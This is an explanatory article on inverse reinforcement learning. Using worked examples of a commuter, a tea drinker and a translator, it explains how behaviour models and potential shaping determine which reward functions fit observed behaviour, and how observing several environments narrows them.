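# Inverting a human policy: which utility functions fit observed behaviour, and how modelling choices change the answer

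## What does it mean to invert a human policy?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what an agent wants from what it does. A researcher starts with a *policy*, a rule that gives the action a person takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. The researcher then tries to infer the *reward function* behind it, which scores each step of what happens by how good it is for that person. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverting this process is harder because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The answer is therefore a set of reward functions, and which ones are in the set depends on what the researcher assumes about how people choose.

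Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, offered three algorithms for it. They wanted to teach a machine a task by showing it an expert, and to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. They already noted the ambiguity, which they called degeneracy.

Economists had already developed their own approach to this problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the economic version to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on individual choices and Rust's 1987 extension of it to choices that unfold over time. For years the two fields worked on much the same equations under different names.

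### A commute, with numbers

Both fields describe a person's situation as a *Markov decision process*. For a commuter on her way to work, the *states* are the situations she can be in: at her home station, at the interchange with the connecting train waiting, at the interchange with the train gone, or at work. The *actions* are what she can do in each state. At home, she can board a direct train, which takes 50 minutes, or a train to the interchange, which takes 20. From the interchange, the rest of the trip takes 20 minutes if the connecting train is waiting and 50 if she has missed it.

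*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. Suppose she makes the connection 80% of the time. Suppose also that she cares only about time, so the reward function gives −1 for each minute of travel.

The last ingredient is the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. The utility of a whole course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

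R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, and each leg of the journey counting as one step, the direct train is worth −50. Changing trains is worth, on average,

−20 + 0.9 × (0.8 × −20 + 0.2 × −50) = −43.4

So she should change trains. If she takes the direct train anyway, her policy obtains 6.6 less utility than the best available policy would, and this difference is her *regret*.

Suppose an observer sees her take the direct train every morning. She may hate missing connections. If a missed connection feels as bad to her as 40 extra minutes of travel, the value of changing trains falls to −50.6 and the direct train is the right choice. Or she may care only about minutes and never have done the calculation. Both explanations predict the same choice every day, so the observer can't tell which is right by watching her for longer. To tell them apart, the observer has to assume something about how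 she chooses, given what she wants.

### The behaviour model

That assumption is the *behaviour model*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. If π is the policy that the observer has seen, the inverse problem is to find every R for which

f(R) = π

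Those reward functions make up the *feasible set*. The function f also depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, because two people who want the same things can behave differently if one of them thinks connections are unreliable or cares less about the future. An observer who gets either of these wrong has the wrong f, even with the right model of how people choose.

Most work in the field uses one of three behaviour models. All three use Q(s, a), the average utility of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. For the commuter who counts only minutes, Q is −43.4 for changing trains and −50 for going direct.

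*Optimal choice* is the model that Ng and Russell used. The person only ever takes the best action, or one of the best if several tie:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

This is simple and, for humans, rather hard to believe. People slip, and they have limited information and limited time to think.

The *softmax* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, lets them slip. Every action has some chance of happening, and better actions are exponentially more likely:

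π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′

The coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches optimal choice. With β = 0.1, the commuter's gap of 6.6 means she changes trains on about 66% of mornings. With β = 1, she takes the direct train about once in 736 mornings. Under this model, taking the direct train every day is therefore very strong evidence that she does not care only about minutes. It would not be strong evidence under a model that allowed for fixed habits.

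*Maximum causal entropy* is the least intuitive of the three. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Brian Ziebart and describe it as the most popular basis for inverse reinforcement learning. Here the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is entropy, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s). It is zero when she always does the same thing in a state and highest when she spreads her choices evenly, and α is the weight on the bonus. The policy that comes out on top is again a softmax,

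π(a | s) = exp(W(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(W(s, a′) / α)

but W is not quite the same as Q:

W(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α ln Σ exp(W(s′, a′) / α) ]

The two models differ in the logarithm. If a state offers two equally good ways onward, this formula gives the state a value α ln 2 higher than either of them. With α = 10, an interchange with two equally fast onward trains is worth 6.9 minutes more than an interchange with one, although a perfect traveller would need only one. The model therefore favours plans that still work out reasonably well after a mistake. Skalse and Abate defend it with an example much like the commuter's choice, in which a person of limited abilities may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route that goes wrong if she misses a connection.

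"Causal" means that the bonus counts only randomness in the person's own choices, given what she knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer point out that also rewarding randomness in the outcomes would push the model towards risky actions simply because they are risky.

### Tea, coffee and water

A smaller example is easier to invert by hand. A person picks tea on 60% of mornings, coffee on 30% and water on 10%. There is only one state, the kitchen in the morning, and today's drink doesn't affect tomorrow. The softmax and maximum causal entropy models are therefore equivalent here (with α = 1/β), so we can use softmax for both.

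Divide one softmax probability by another and the sum underneath cancels. Take logarithms, and what is left is the difference in utility:

ln( π(tea) / π(coffee) ) = β × (utility of tea − utility of coffee)

The person chooses tea twice as often as coffee, so with a coefficient of 1 the utility gap between them is ln 2, or 0.69. They choose coffee three times as often as water, so that gap is ln 3, or 1.10. A coefficient of 2 means the person chooses more carefully, so smaller differences in utility produce the same percentages, and both gaps halve. We can't tell from the percentages which coefficient is right. We also can't tell the level of the three utilities, because adding 10 to each would leave the percentages unchanged.

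Under a strict model of optimal choice, a person would choose all three drinks only if they were equally good, which is surely not what a 60/30/10 split suggests. A looser model treats the most common choice as the best and the rest as noise. This ranks tea first but doesn't rank coffee against water.

| Behaviour model | Tea over coffee | Coffee over water |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, coefficient 1 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
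| Softmax, coefficient 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Optimal choice, read strictly | 0 | 0 |
| "The commonest choice is best" | 0 or more | unknown |

Even the softmax rows can be read in two ways, and the choice of reading matters more than the choice of coefficient. On the usual machine-learning reading, tea is always best for this person, and she makes a fairly bad mistake one morning in ten by drinking water. Rawat and Rust show that the same formula also describes someone who never makes a mistake but whose tastes shift from day to day for reasons an observer cannot see. On this reading, which economists use, she drinks water on the mornings when she wants it. The formula is exact only if the shifts in her tastes follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

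Suppose that a helpful machine takes over and serves tea every day. With a coefficient of 1, if her other choices were slips, the machine makes her better off by an average of 0.39 a morning, the regret of her own policy. If they reflected shifting tastes, it makes her worse off by an average of 0.51 a morning. Both cases have the same choice percentages and the same inferred utility gaps, 0.69 and 1.10.

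### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Copying what the person does would be simpler than recovering a reward function, and it may be enough for a machine that only has to do the same job in the same place. But a reward function has two uses that a copy of the behaviour does not.

One reason to infer utilities is to predict behaviour when circumstances change. If the kitchen runs out of tea, the recorded policy has no entry for that morning, but the softmax utilities predict coffee 75% of the time and water 25%, whichever coefficient the observer picked. (Rescaling the old percentages gives the same numbers, but that amounts to making the softmax assumption.) Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the general point to Russell: even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. The textbook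 *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a driving example. A robot could copy an expert's turns, or it could learn that the expert likes faster roads and fewer stop signs, which is still some use in a town where the expert has never driven.

Economists want reward functions for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data are little help in predicting what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a group of economists instead inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. The economists found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Copying the owners' past behaviour could not have produced this forecast, but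 the forecast is only as good as the economists' model of those owners.

In the survey's largest example, Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Routes recommended using this function were 16 to 24% better by the researchers' measure of quality.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims only that inferred rewards carry over to new environments "in principle", because reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can differ in ways that matter in another.

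A perfect copy also cannot do better than the original, so a copy of the commuter takes the direct train forever. Skalse makes this argument with chess in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. A program trained to imitate strong human players might end up slightly better than any of them by combining the best play of each, but to invent new strategies and play far better than humans, it needs something like a reward to maximise. *What is ambitious value learning?* applies this to human life in general, where the hope is to learn what people care about well enough that a more capable system can get them more of it than they could get for themselves.

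Inferring the right rewards matters much more when a system is meant to improve on a person's behaviour than when it is only meant to imitate it. Skalse and Abate point out that, for imitation alone, it hardly matters whether the inferred rewards are the person's real ones, so long as the behaviour comes out right. A system meant to improve on the behaviour departs from it exactly where it believes the person is making a mistake, and its beliefs about her mistakes come from the behaviour model.

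The feasible set can be very large. Under optimal choice it always includes the reward function that scores everything zero, as Arora and Doshi note, because that function makes every action equally good. More data of the same kind would not fix this. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall Russell's observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. The inferred rewards may also be sensitive to errors in the behaviour model, which are unavoidable because no model will match a real person exactly. Skalse asks whether the error in the inferred rewards stays roughly in proportion to the error in the model. If it does, inverse reinforcement learning may be a workable way to learn what people want. If small errors in the model can produce large errors in the rewards, he thinks researchers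 should probably give up on it.

A system usually has to act while many reward functions still fit everything it has seen. It could choose the policy whose worst result across those functions is least bad, or the one that does best on average, and these can be quite different.

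## Which utility functions fit the behaviour if the model of the person is right?

Suppose the observer knows a person's whole policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and which behaviour model is right. More than one reward function still fits, but the observer can write down all of them. How much they differ from one another depends heavily on which behaviour model is right.

Suppose a translator works either at home or in the library across the road. At the start of each hour she chooses whether to stay where she is or cross over. Her discount factor is 0.9. She goes to the library if she is at home, and stays if she is already there.

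### Optimal choice as a list of inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell answered this for a person who always chooses optimally. They let the reward depend only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. Write P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the actions she takes, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Write P_a for the same table when she takes some other action a. Her policy is optimal exactly when, in every row,

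(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The middle term, (I − γP_π)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. It adds up her discounted chances of being in each state now, one step from now, two steps from now and so on. Multiplying it by R gives V, the utility of starting in each state and sticking to her policy. The bracket in front takes the average V of the states her own action leads to and subtracts the average V of the states the other action leads to. The reward of the present state drops out because she collects it whatever she does, a step shown in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Checking single-step departures is enough, because if no single departure from the policy increases her utility, no series of them does either.

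For the translator, the library is worth 10 × R(library), since she stays there for good and the discounted hours add up to 10. Home is worth R(home) + 9 × R(library). Her own action always leads to the library and the alternative always leads home, so both rows of the inequality come to the same thing:

10 R(library) − R(home) − 9 R(library) ≥ 0, or R(library) ≥ R(home)

That is all her behaviour implies. She may love the library and be indifferent to home, or hate both and hate home slightly more. Any reward that is equal in all states always satisfies the inequality, including the all-zero reward, which turns it into 0 ≥ 0.

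*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the constraints are all linear in R, and that the observer can compute them from the environment and the policy alone. So it is easy to test whether a given reward function belongs to the set. The inequality is less helpful for finding members of the set, because V depends on R.

### Choose any values, then any penalties

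Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turned the condition into a recipe. Their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, and every member of the feasible set has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

where s′ is the next state. To build one, pick any number V(s) for each state. This settles the reward of every action the person takes, because ζ is zero for those. For each action she doesn't take, pick any penalty ζ that is zero or more.

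This works because, for an action she takes, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows equals V(s), so the arbitrary numbers are the true values of following her policy. Any other action falls short of V(s) by the penalty ζ. If all the penalties are above zero, her policy is the only optimal one.

Here are two reward functions made this way for the translator. Both use a penalty of 1 on each action she avoids, and they differ only in V.

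| | Library reward | Walking reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value chosen for home | 10 | 10 |
| Value chosen for the library | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for going to the library | 1 | 10 |
| Reward for staying in the library | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for going home | 0 | −10 |

The library reward describes someone who likes working in the library and gets 1 for each hour there. The walking reward describes someone who doesn't care where she sits, but loves crossing the road in one direction and dreads crossing it in the other. These motives have almost nothing in common, but under both rewards the right action beats the wrong one by exactly 1 in each state. For instance, when she is at home under the walking reward, going is worth 10 and staying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

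### A cone of rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) picture the whole set geometrically in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. If the translator starts at home, her policy spends 10% of its discounted time on going to the library and 90% on staying there. A policy's utility is then, up to a constant factor, the sum of each share times the reward for that combination.

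The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. For the translator, starting from home, this shape is a triangle. Its corners correspond to settling in the library, staying at home forever, and crossing the road every hour. Policies that mix these lie between the corners.

A reward function is a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is the point that lies furthest in that direction. Inverting a policy means finding every direction in which no other point lies further than the policy's own. These directions form a cone with the all-zero reward at its tip. Doubling any reward in the cone, or adding two of them, gives another reward in the cone. The cone is wide for a policy at a corner and much thinner for a policy partway along an edge, where the reward has to make both ends of the edge equally good.

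Kim and colleagues also express the set as a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large. A reward function fits if the software can find a number v(s) for each state s that meets two conditions. For every action in s, the reward plus the discounted v of what follows must be no more than v(s), and v at the start must equal the utility the person actually gets.

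An observer can't see what a person would do in places she never reaches, such as the translator's home if she starts in the library. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore impose the conditions only in states she has some probability of visiting, which makes the feasible set even larger. They also note that it is unbounded under all three standard behaviour models, so it contains rewards of any size.

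### Changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal

The library reward and the walking reward differ by *potential shaping*, which Skalse and Abate credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Give each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward of every step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step now earns the discounted score of the state it leads to and pays the score of the state it leaves. Over a whole course of events, the discounted sum of these extra terms is

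[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every sequence of events that starts in the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, whatever the person does, so the comparison between any two policies doesn't change.

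The library reward becomes the walking reward if we give the library a score of 10 and home a score of 0. Going to the library then earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and staying there earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The walking reward therefore gives the translator the whole value of settling in the library when she arrives, and takes 10 away if she leaves. Starting from home, both rewards give 10 for settling in the library, 5.3 for crossing every hour and 0 for never leaving the house. Starting from the library, every plan is worth 10 less under the walking reward than under the library reward.

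Adding a constant to every reward is the case of potential shaping where every state has the same score. This is the same freedom that left the level of the tea drinker's utilities unknown.

Another change becomes possible when the reward of a step depends on how it turns out. The commuter makes her connection 80% of the time, and so far her reward for the leg to the interchange has been −20. Suppose instead that making the connection gives her a small thrill, worth 10 minutes, and missing it upsets her as much as 40 extra minutes would. The reward for the leg is then −10 or −60, and the average is

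0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−60) = −20

Her choices depend only on this average, so they can't show whether she feels anything about connections. Skalse and Abate use the term *S′-redistribution* for a change that moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Such a change can also alter the rewards of impossible steps in any way. Earlier work on ambiguity, by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues, missed this ambiguity because it used rewards that did not depend on the next state.

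If the person chooses optimally, we also can't infer the scale of her rewards from her behaviour, because multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change which action is best in each state.

### Why noisy choices reveal more

Optimal choice also leaves open the penalties on the actions a person avoids, and this is the most serious ambiguity. The penalties can be anything from zero up, and they don't have to be in proportion to one another. Under the softmax and maximum causal entropy models, the person takes every action some of the time, and the frequencies determine the penalties.

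The reward still has the form given by Metelli and colleagues, V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a), where V can be any function. The three models differ only in ζ.

| Behaviour model | Penalty ζ(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Optimal choice | 0 if she takes a; otherwise any number from 0 up |
| Softmax | (1/β) ln( probability of her likeliest action in s / π(a given s) ) |
| Maximum causal entropy | −α ln π(a given s) |

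The softmax entry follows from taking logarithms of the model's formula, as with the tea and coffee. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the entropy version for tasks of fixed length with α = 1. In that version, V includes the bonus for unpredictability, so even her favourite action carries a penalty, which the bonus offsets.

Suppose the translator follows the softmax model with β = 1. Under either of her two reward functions, she picks the better action in 73% of hours and the worse one in 27%. An observer can infer from these percentages that each of the worse actions has a penalty of ln(73/27), or about 1. Her reward function consists of four numbers, one for each action in each state. The data leave two degrees of freedom, the values of home and library, so the reward functions that fit form a plane instead of a cone.

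The remaining freedom in V is potential shaping, with Φ = −V. If rewards can depend on the next state, S′-redistribution is the only other freedom. Skalse and Abate prove this in general: two reward functions have the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and the same holds for maximum causal entropy. They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by those two changes and positive scaling. So every member of the feasible set ranks all policies in the same order in the environment where the observer watched the person. An observer who only wants to know which of two ways of spending her day the translator would prefer doesn't need to know whether she likes the library or the walk.

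The two noisy models, softmax and maximum causal entropy, can give different sets of reward functions even with α = 1/β. They give the same set for the translator because her choices are equally reliable at home and in the library, and the penalties differ only by a constant 0.31. If she were more decisive in the library than at home, the sets would differ.

An optimal policy, in contrast, does not determine how the other policies rank. If the translator's penalty for leaving the library rises from 1 to 3 and the penalty for staying at home remains 1, settling in the library is still optimal. Starting from home, never going out gives her 10 less utility than the best policy under both versions. Crossing the road every hour gives her 4.7 less under the first version and 14.2 less under the second, so it goes from better than never going out to worse. An observer who assumes softmax would notice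 the change, because she would leave the library in 5% of hours instead of 27%. A perfectly optimal translator would never be seen leaving under either version.

Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. In those, knowing which action is better is enough to rank every possible mixture of the two. With a third action, knowing the best one may not be enough, since someone who drinks only tea doesn't reveal whether they prefer coffee or water. The behaviour can still determine the ranking in some cases, such as when a person with three options treats two of them as joint best.

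Which reward functions fit also depends on how the person handles ties. If she takes every optimal action at least some of the time, her behaviour shows exactly which actions are optimal, so all the reward functions that fit have the same optimal policies. The all-zero reward then doesn't fit the translator's behaviour, because under it she would wander back and forth. If she may break ties however she likes, as Ng and Russell allow, the all-zero reward fits again, and the observer can't be sure which policies are optimal for her.

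Under softmax, a person who makes mistakes reveals more about her utility function than one who never does, because the more utility a mistake loses, the less often she makes it. Learning from rare mistakes takes a lot of data. In Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee for estimating a reward function from recorded behaviour, the amount of data grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is a lower limit on how often the person takes any action. An action she takes once in a thousand times needs a hundred times as much data as one she takes once in ten. If she never takes an action, the logarithm of its probability is infinite and no finite reward function fits. All of this assumes that her mistakes follow the softmax formula.

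### The economists' version: Afriat's inequalities

Economists solved a closely related problem with shopping lists. Sydney Afriat (1967), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, asked when a finite list of purchases could have come from a shopper who gets as much utility as her budget allows. For each purchase i, the economist knows the prices and the basket she bought. The purchases fit some utility function exactly when there is a number uᵢ for each purchase, and a positive number λᵢ, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

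uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at prices i − cost of basket i at prices i)

Here uᵢ is the utility of basket i, and λᵢ is what an extra pound was worth to her on day i. If basket j would have cost less that day, the bracket is negative, and j must be worse than i because she could have bought it and didn't. If j would have cost more, she may well have preferred it, but by at most λᵢ times the extra cost.

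Suppose a loaf costs £1 and a bag of apples £2 on Monday, and she buys four loaves and one bag for £6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys one loaf and four bags, again for £6. Each basket would have cost £9 on the other day. With both λs equal to 1, the inequalities require only that the two utilities differ by at most 3, so she could prefer either basket.

Now suppose she bought the two baskets on the opposite days. Each day she spends £9 and passes up the other basket, which costs £6 that day. The inequalities now require each basket to be worse than the other, so no utility function fits.

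Afriat's condition, like Ng and Russell's, is a set of linear inequalities. A shopper who is indifferent to everything could buy anything, so Afriat excludes her by requiring the λs to be positive, which means that more money is always worth something. Ng and Russell have no such requirement, so their condition allows the equivalent trivial answer, the all-zero reward. If the purchases fit any utility function for a shopper who always wants more, they also fit one with diminishing returns, so a finite set of purchases can never prove that her returns are increasing.

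The economists' test does have the advantage that a shopper can fail it. Every deterministic policy passes Ng and Russell's test, even one that looks insane. It is always optimal for some reward function, because it contains only one choice for each situation and so its choices can't contradict each other.

### Picking one reward function from the set

Most early methods returned one reward function rather than the whole set, since an ordinary reinforcement learning program needs one as its input. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) explains that an arbitrary member of the set may not be useful, because some members are degenerate, such as a constant reward, which is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues found that fixing the scale does not solve this. They require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, but a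 constant reward can still meet both conditions, so software given only the constraints may return it.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes how their program does this. It takes the gap in value between the best action and the next best in each state, called the *margin*, and maximises the sum of these gaps. Doubling the rewards would double the margin, so the program also needs a limit on their size, and it subtracts a penalty for large rewards.

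If the translator's rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty on their size is small, the inferred rewards are 1 for the library and −1 for home. If the penalty is large, both are 0. Her behaviour is equally consistent with both answers and with rewards of 1 for the library and 0.99 for home. It shows only that the library is at least as good for her as home, and the rest comes from the limits and the penalty that the researcher chose.

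The method in the 2024 linear programming paper picks the reward function with the widest gap between the observed policy and a deliberately poor one, such as choosing at random. If someone only ever drinks tea and rewards range from 0 to 1, the method assigns 1 to tea and 0 to both coffee and water. These rewards imply that she is indifferent between coffee and water, though she has never chosen between them. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) recast the problem as a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups. They showed that with n states and k actions, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk) is enough to recover a reward function that makes the specified policy optimal. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't establish that the reward function is the person's own.

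Margin methods also rely on the demonstrator acting well. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list poor performance with suboptimal experts as a weakness of maximum margin planning, a 2006 method in the same family.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered the many patterns of behaviour consistent with the averages in a set of demonstrations, and chose the most random one to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. In that pattern, the probability of a course of events rises exponentially with its reward. The maximum causal entropy model grew out of this work, and a rule for choosing between patterns that fit the data equally well became a theory of how people behave. As a theory of behaviour, it is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because it specifies how often a person makes a mistake of any given size.

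Even this does not single out one reward function, because potential shaping is still possible. In practice the modeller chooses among the remaining rewards by choosing the *features*, the measurable quantities that the reward may depend on. The program can find only the library reward if the only feature is hours spent in the library, and only the walking reward if the features are trips in each direction. Both rewards reproduce the translator's 73% exactly, so a good fit is no evidence for either.

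Such a choice hides less serious differences under the noisy models, where the rejected candidates would have ranked every policy in the same way, at least in the original environment. Under optimal choice, they might have ranked some policies differently. Suppose the library closes its reading room, so that the translator can visit but not settle, and a helper has to decide whether she would rather stay at home or go back and forth. The penalties of 1 and 1 favour going back and forth, while the penalties of 1 and 3 favour staying at home. Ng and Russell's original form can't represent the second answer, because if rewards depend only on the state and the library is better than home, going back and forth always beats staying at home. A researcher who picked that form for convenience would have ruled out the second answer without noticing.

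Lazzati and Metelli call methods that pick an arbitrary reward function from the set "best-case" methods, because they do well if that function happens to be the person's real one. They cite several experiments in which such methods failed once the setting changed.

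## Does watching more behaviour narrow the set, and does the result carry over to a new environment?

An observer could collect more evidence instead of picking one reward function arbitrarily. She could watch the same person for longer, watch him in a different environment, or watch other people who want the same thing. Watching for longer hardly helps. Watching new environments or new people can narrow the set of possible reward functions a great deal, but both methods require information that may be hard to get.

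### Watching for longer

An observer can estimate a person's policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues point out that these frequencies converge on the true policy if the person keeps returning to every state. But the feasible set already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so even a perfect estimate doesn't narrow it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that with a single expert, the value of each state is still free. However long we watched the translator, we still wouldn't know whether she likes the library or the walk.

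Counting also assumes that the policy stays the same, but people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees what she does but not the rewards she experiences.

Suppose we know only that she is a *no-regret learner*, which means that her average regret per step shrinks to zero over time. She eventually takes the best action almost always, so the observer can do well by guessing that her last action is the best one. In a problem with a single state, if her total regret is at most f(T) after T steps, the total regret of these guesses is at most f(T) + 1. But the observer can't always learn how good the other actions are. For any method of estimating this, there is some no-regret learner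 for whom the average error never shrinks. Watching an expert who always acts optimally leaves the same information unknown, for much the same reason.

A learner who follows the softmax model reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she chooses by her current estimates of each action's value, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then treat all her past choices as if they came from one fixed policy, and the average error in the inferred rewards still shrinks as she makes more choices. Suppose the tea drinker is new to all three drinks and chooses evenly among them for 30 mornings, then settles into her 60/30/10 pattern. The true utility gap between tea and water is 1.79. An observer who estimates the gap from her total choice counts would get 0.77 after 60 mornings and 1.71 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that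 a similar guarantee holds for predicting her eventual policy.

### The same person in another environment

Observing the person in a new environment is more informative. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which lets the observer compare the two rewards.

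Amin and Singh call ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability* if another experiment could remove it, and *representational unidentifiability* if no experiment could. When rewards depend only on the state, as theirs do, no experiment can determine their scale or level, which is harmless because these are only a choice of units. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, because it fits any behaviour. A constant reward would mean that the person is indifferent, which is a real hypothesis, so the observer has to exclude it by assumption. Amin and Singh do this by requiring a method to succeed only when the true reward isn't constant.

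Apart from that, an experimenter who can build any environment can learn the rewards to any precision, and surprisingly fast. She first finds the best state by pairing up the states, letting the person choose one from each pair, and repeating this with the chosen states, which halves the candidates every round. She finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for every other state s, she offers a choice between staying in s for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best state otherwise. She raises p if the person takes the gamble and lowers it if not. When the person is indifferent, the reward of s is 1 − p, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

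One environment can contain many of these choices at once, so the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The method amounts to asking someone questions by rebuilding their environment each time, which Amin and Singh agree is unrealistic.

They therefore also studied an experimenter with a limited choice of environments, who each time picks the one guaranteed to remove the largest part of the feasible set. They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many maze and method combinations they tried left an error above 5 on some square. After the experimenter had picked 25 mazes one by one, the largest error was 0.27. With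 25 random mazes it was 0.97, almost the full value of one of the small rewards. So it matters which environments the observer sees, and someone who watches people in ordinary life usually can't choose them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up to this work, notes that earlier studies with several environments aimed only to mimic behaviour in those environments, whereas it aims to generalise to new tasks.

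### When two environments are enough

For a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model, Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough. Her reward in the first environment is V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + α ln π(a | s), as before, with V unknown. In the second environment, the observer sees a different policy π̃, and there is a different unknown value function Ṽ. The reward is the same in both, so she can set the two expressions equal:

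V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − Ṽ(s) + γ̃ Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)] = α ln( π̃(a | s) / π(a | s) )

With n states and k actions, there are nk such equations, one for each state-action pair, and only 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine V up to a constant, and the reward follows from V.

Changing the discount factor is enough to distinguish the translator's library reward from her walking reward. An observer can't easily make her less patient, but can make the working day likely to end sooner. If each hour there is a 4 in 9 chance that a fire alarm ends the day, her discount factor effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With β = 1, she would still pick the better action in 73% of hours under the library reward, but in 99% under the walking reward, which she receives in full on arrival.

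Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment may be unnecessary if the task ends at a known time and the rewards don't change along the way. In the last hour of the day, the translator's choice depends only on the immediate reward, because there are no later rewards to consider. A translator who likes the library makes the better choice 73% of the time, while one who loves the walk almost always does.

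Two environments are not always enough to identify the reward. Suppose they differ only in which library desk the translator ends up at. A potential that separates home from the library but treats all desks alike works in both environments, so the observer still can't tell the library reward from the walking reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this condition in terms of shaping, where the observer can't identify the reward if a potential in one environment and a potential in the other change it in the same way.

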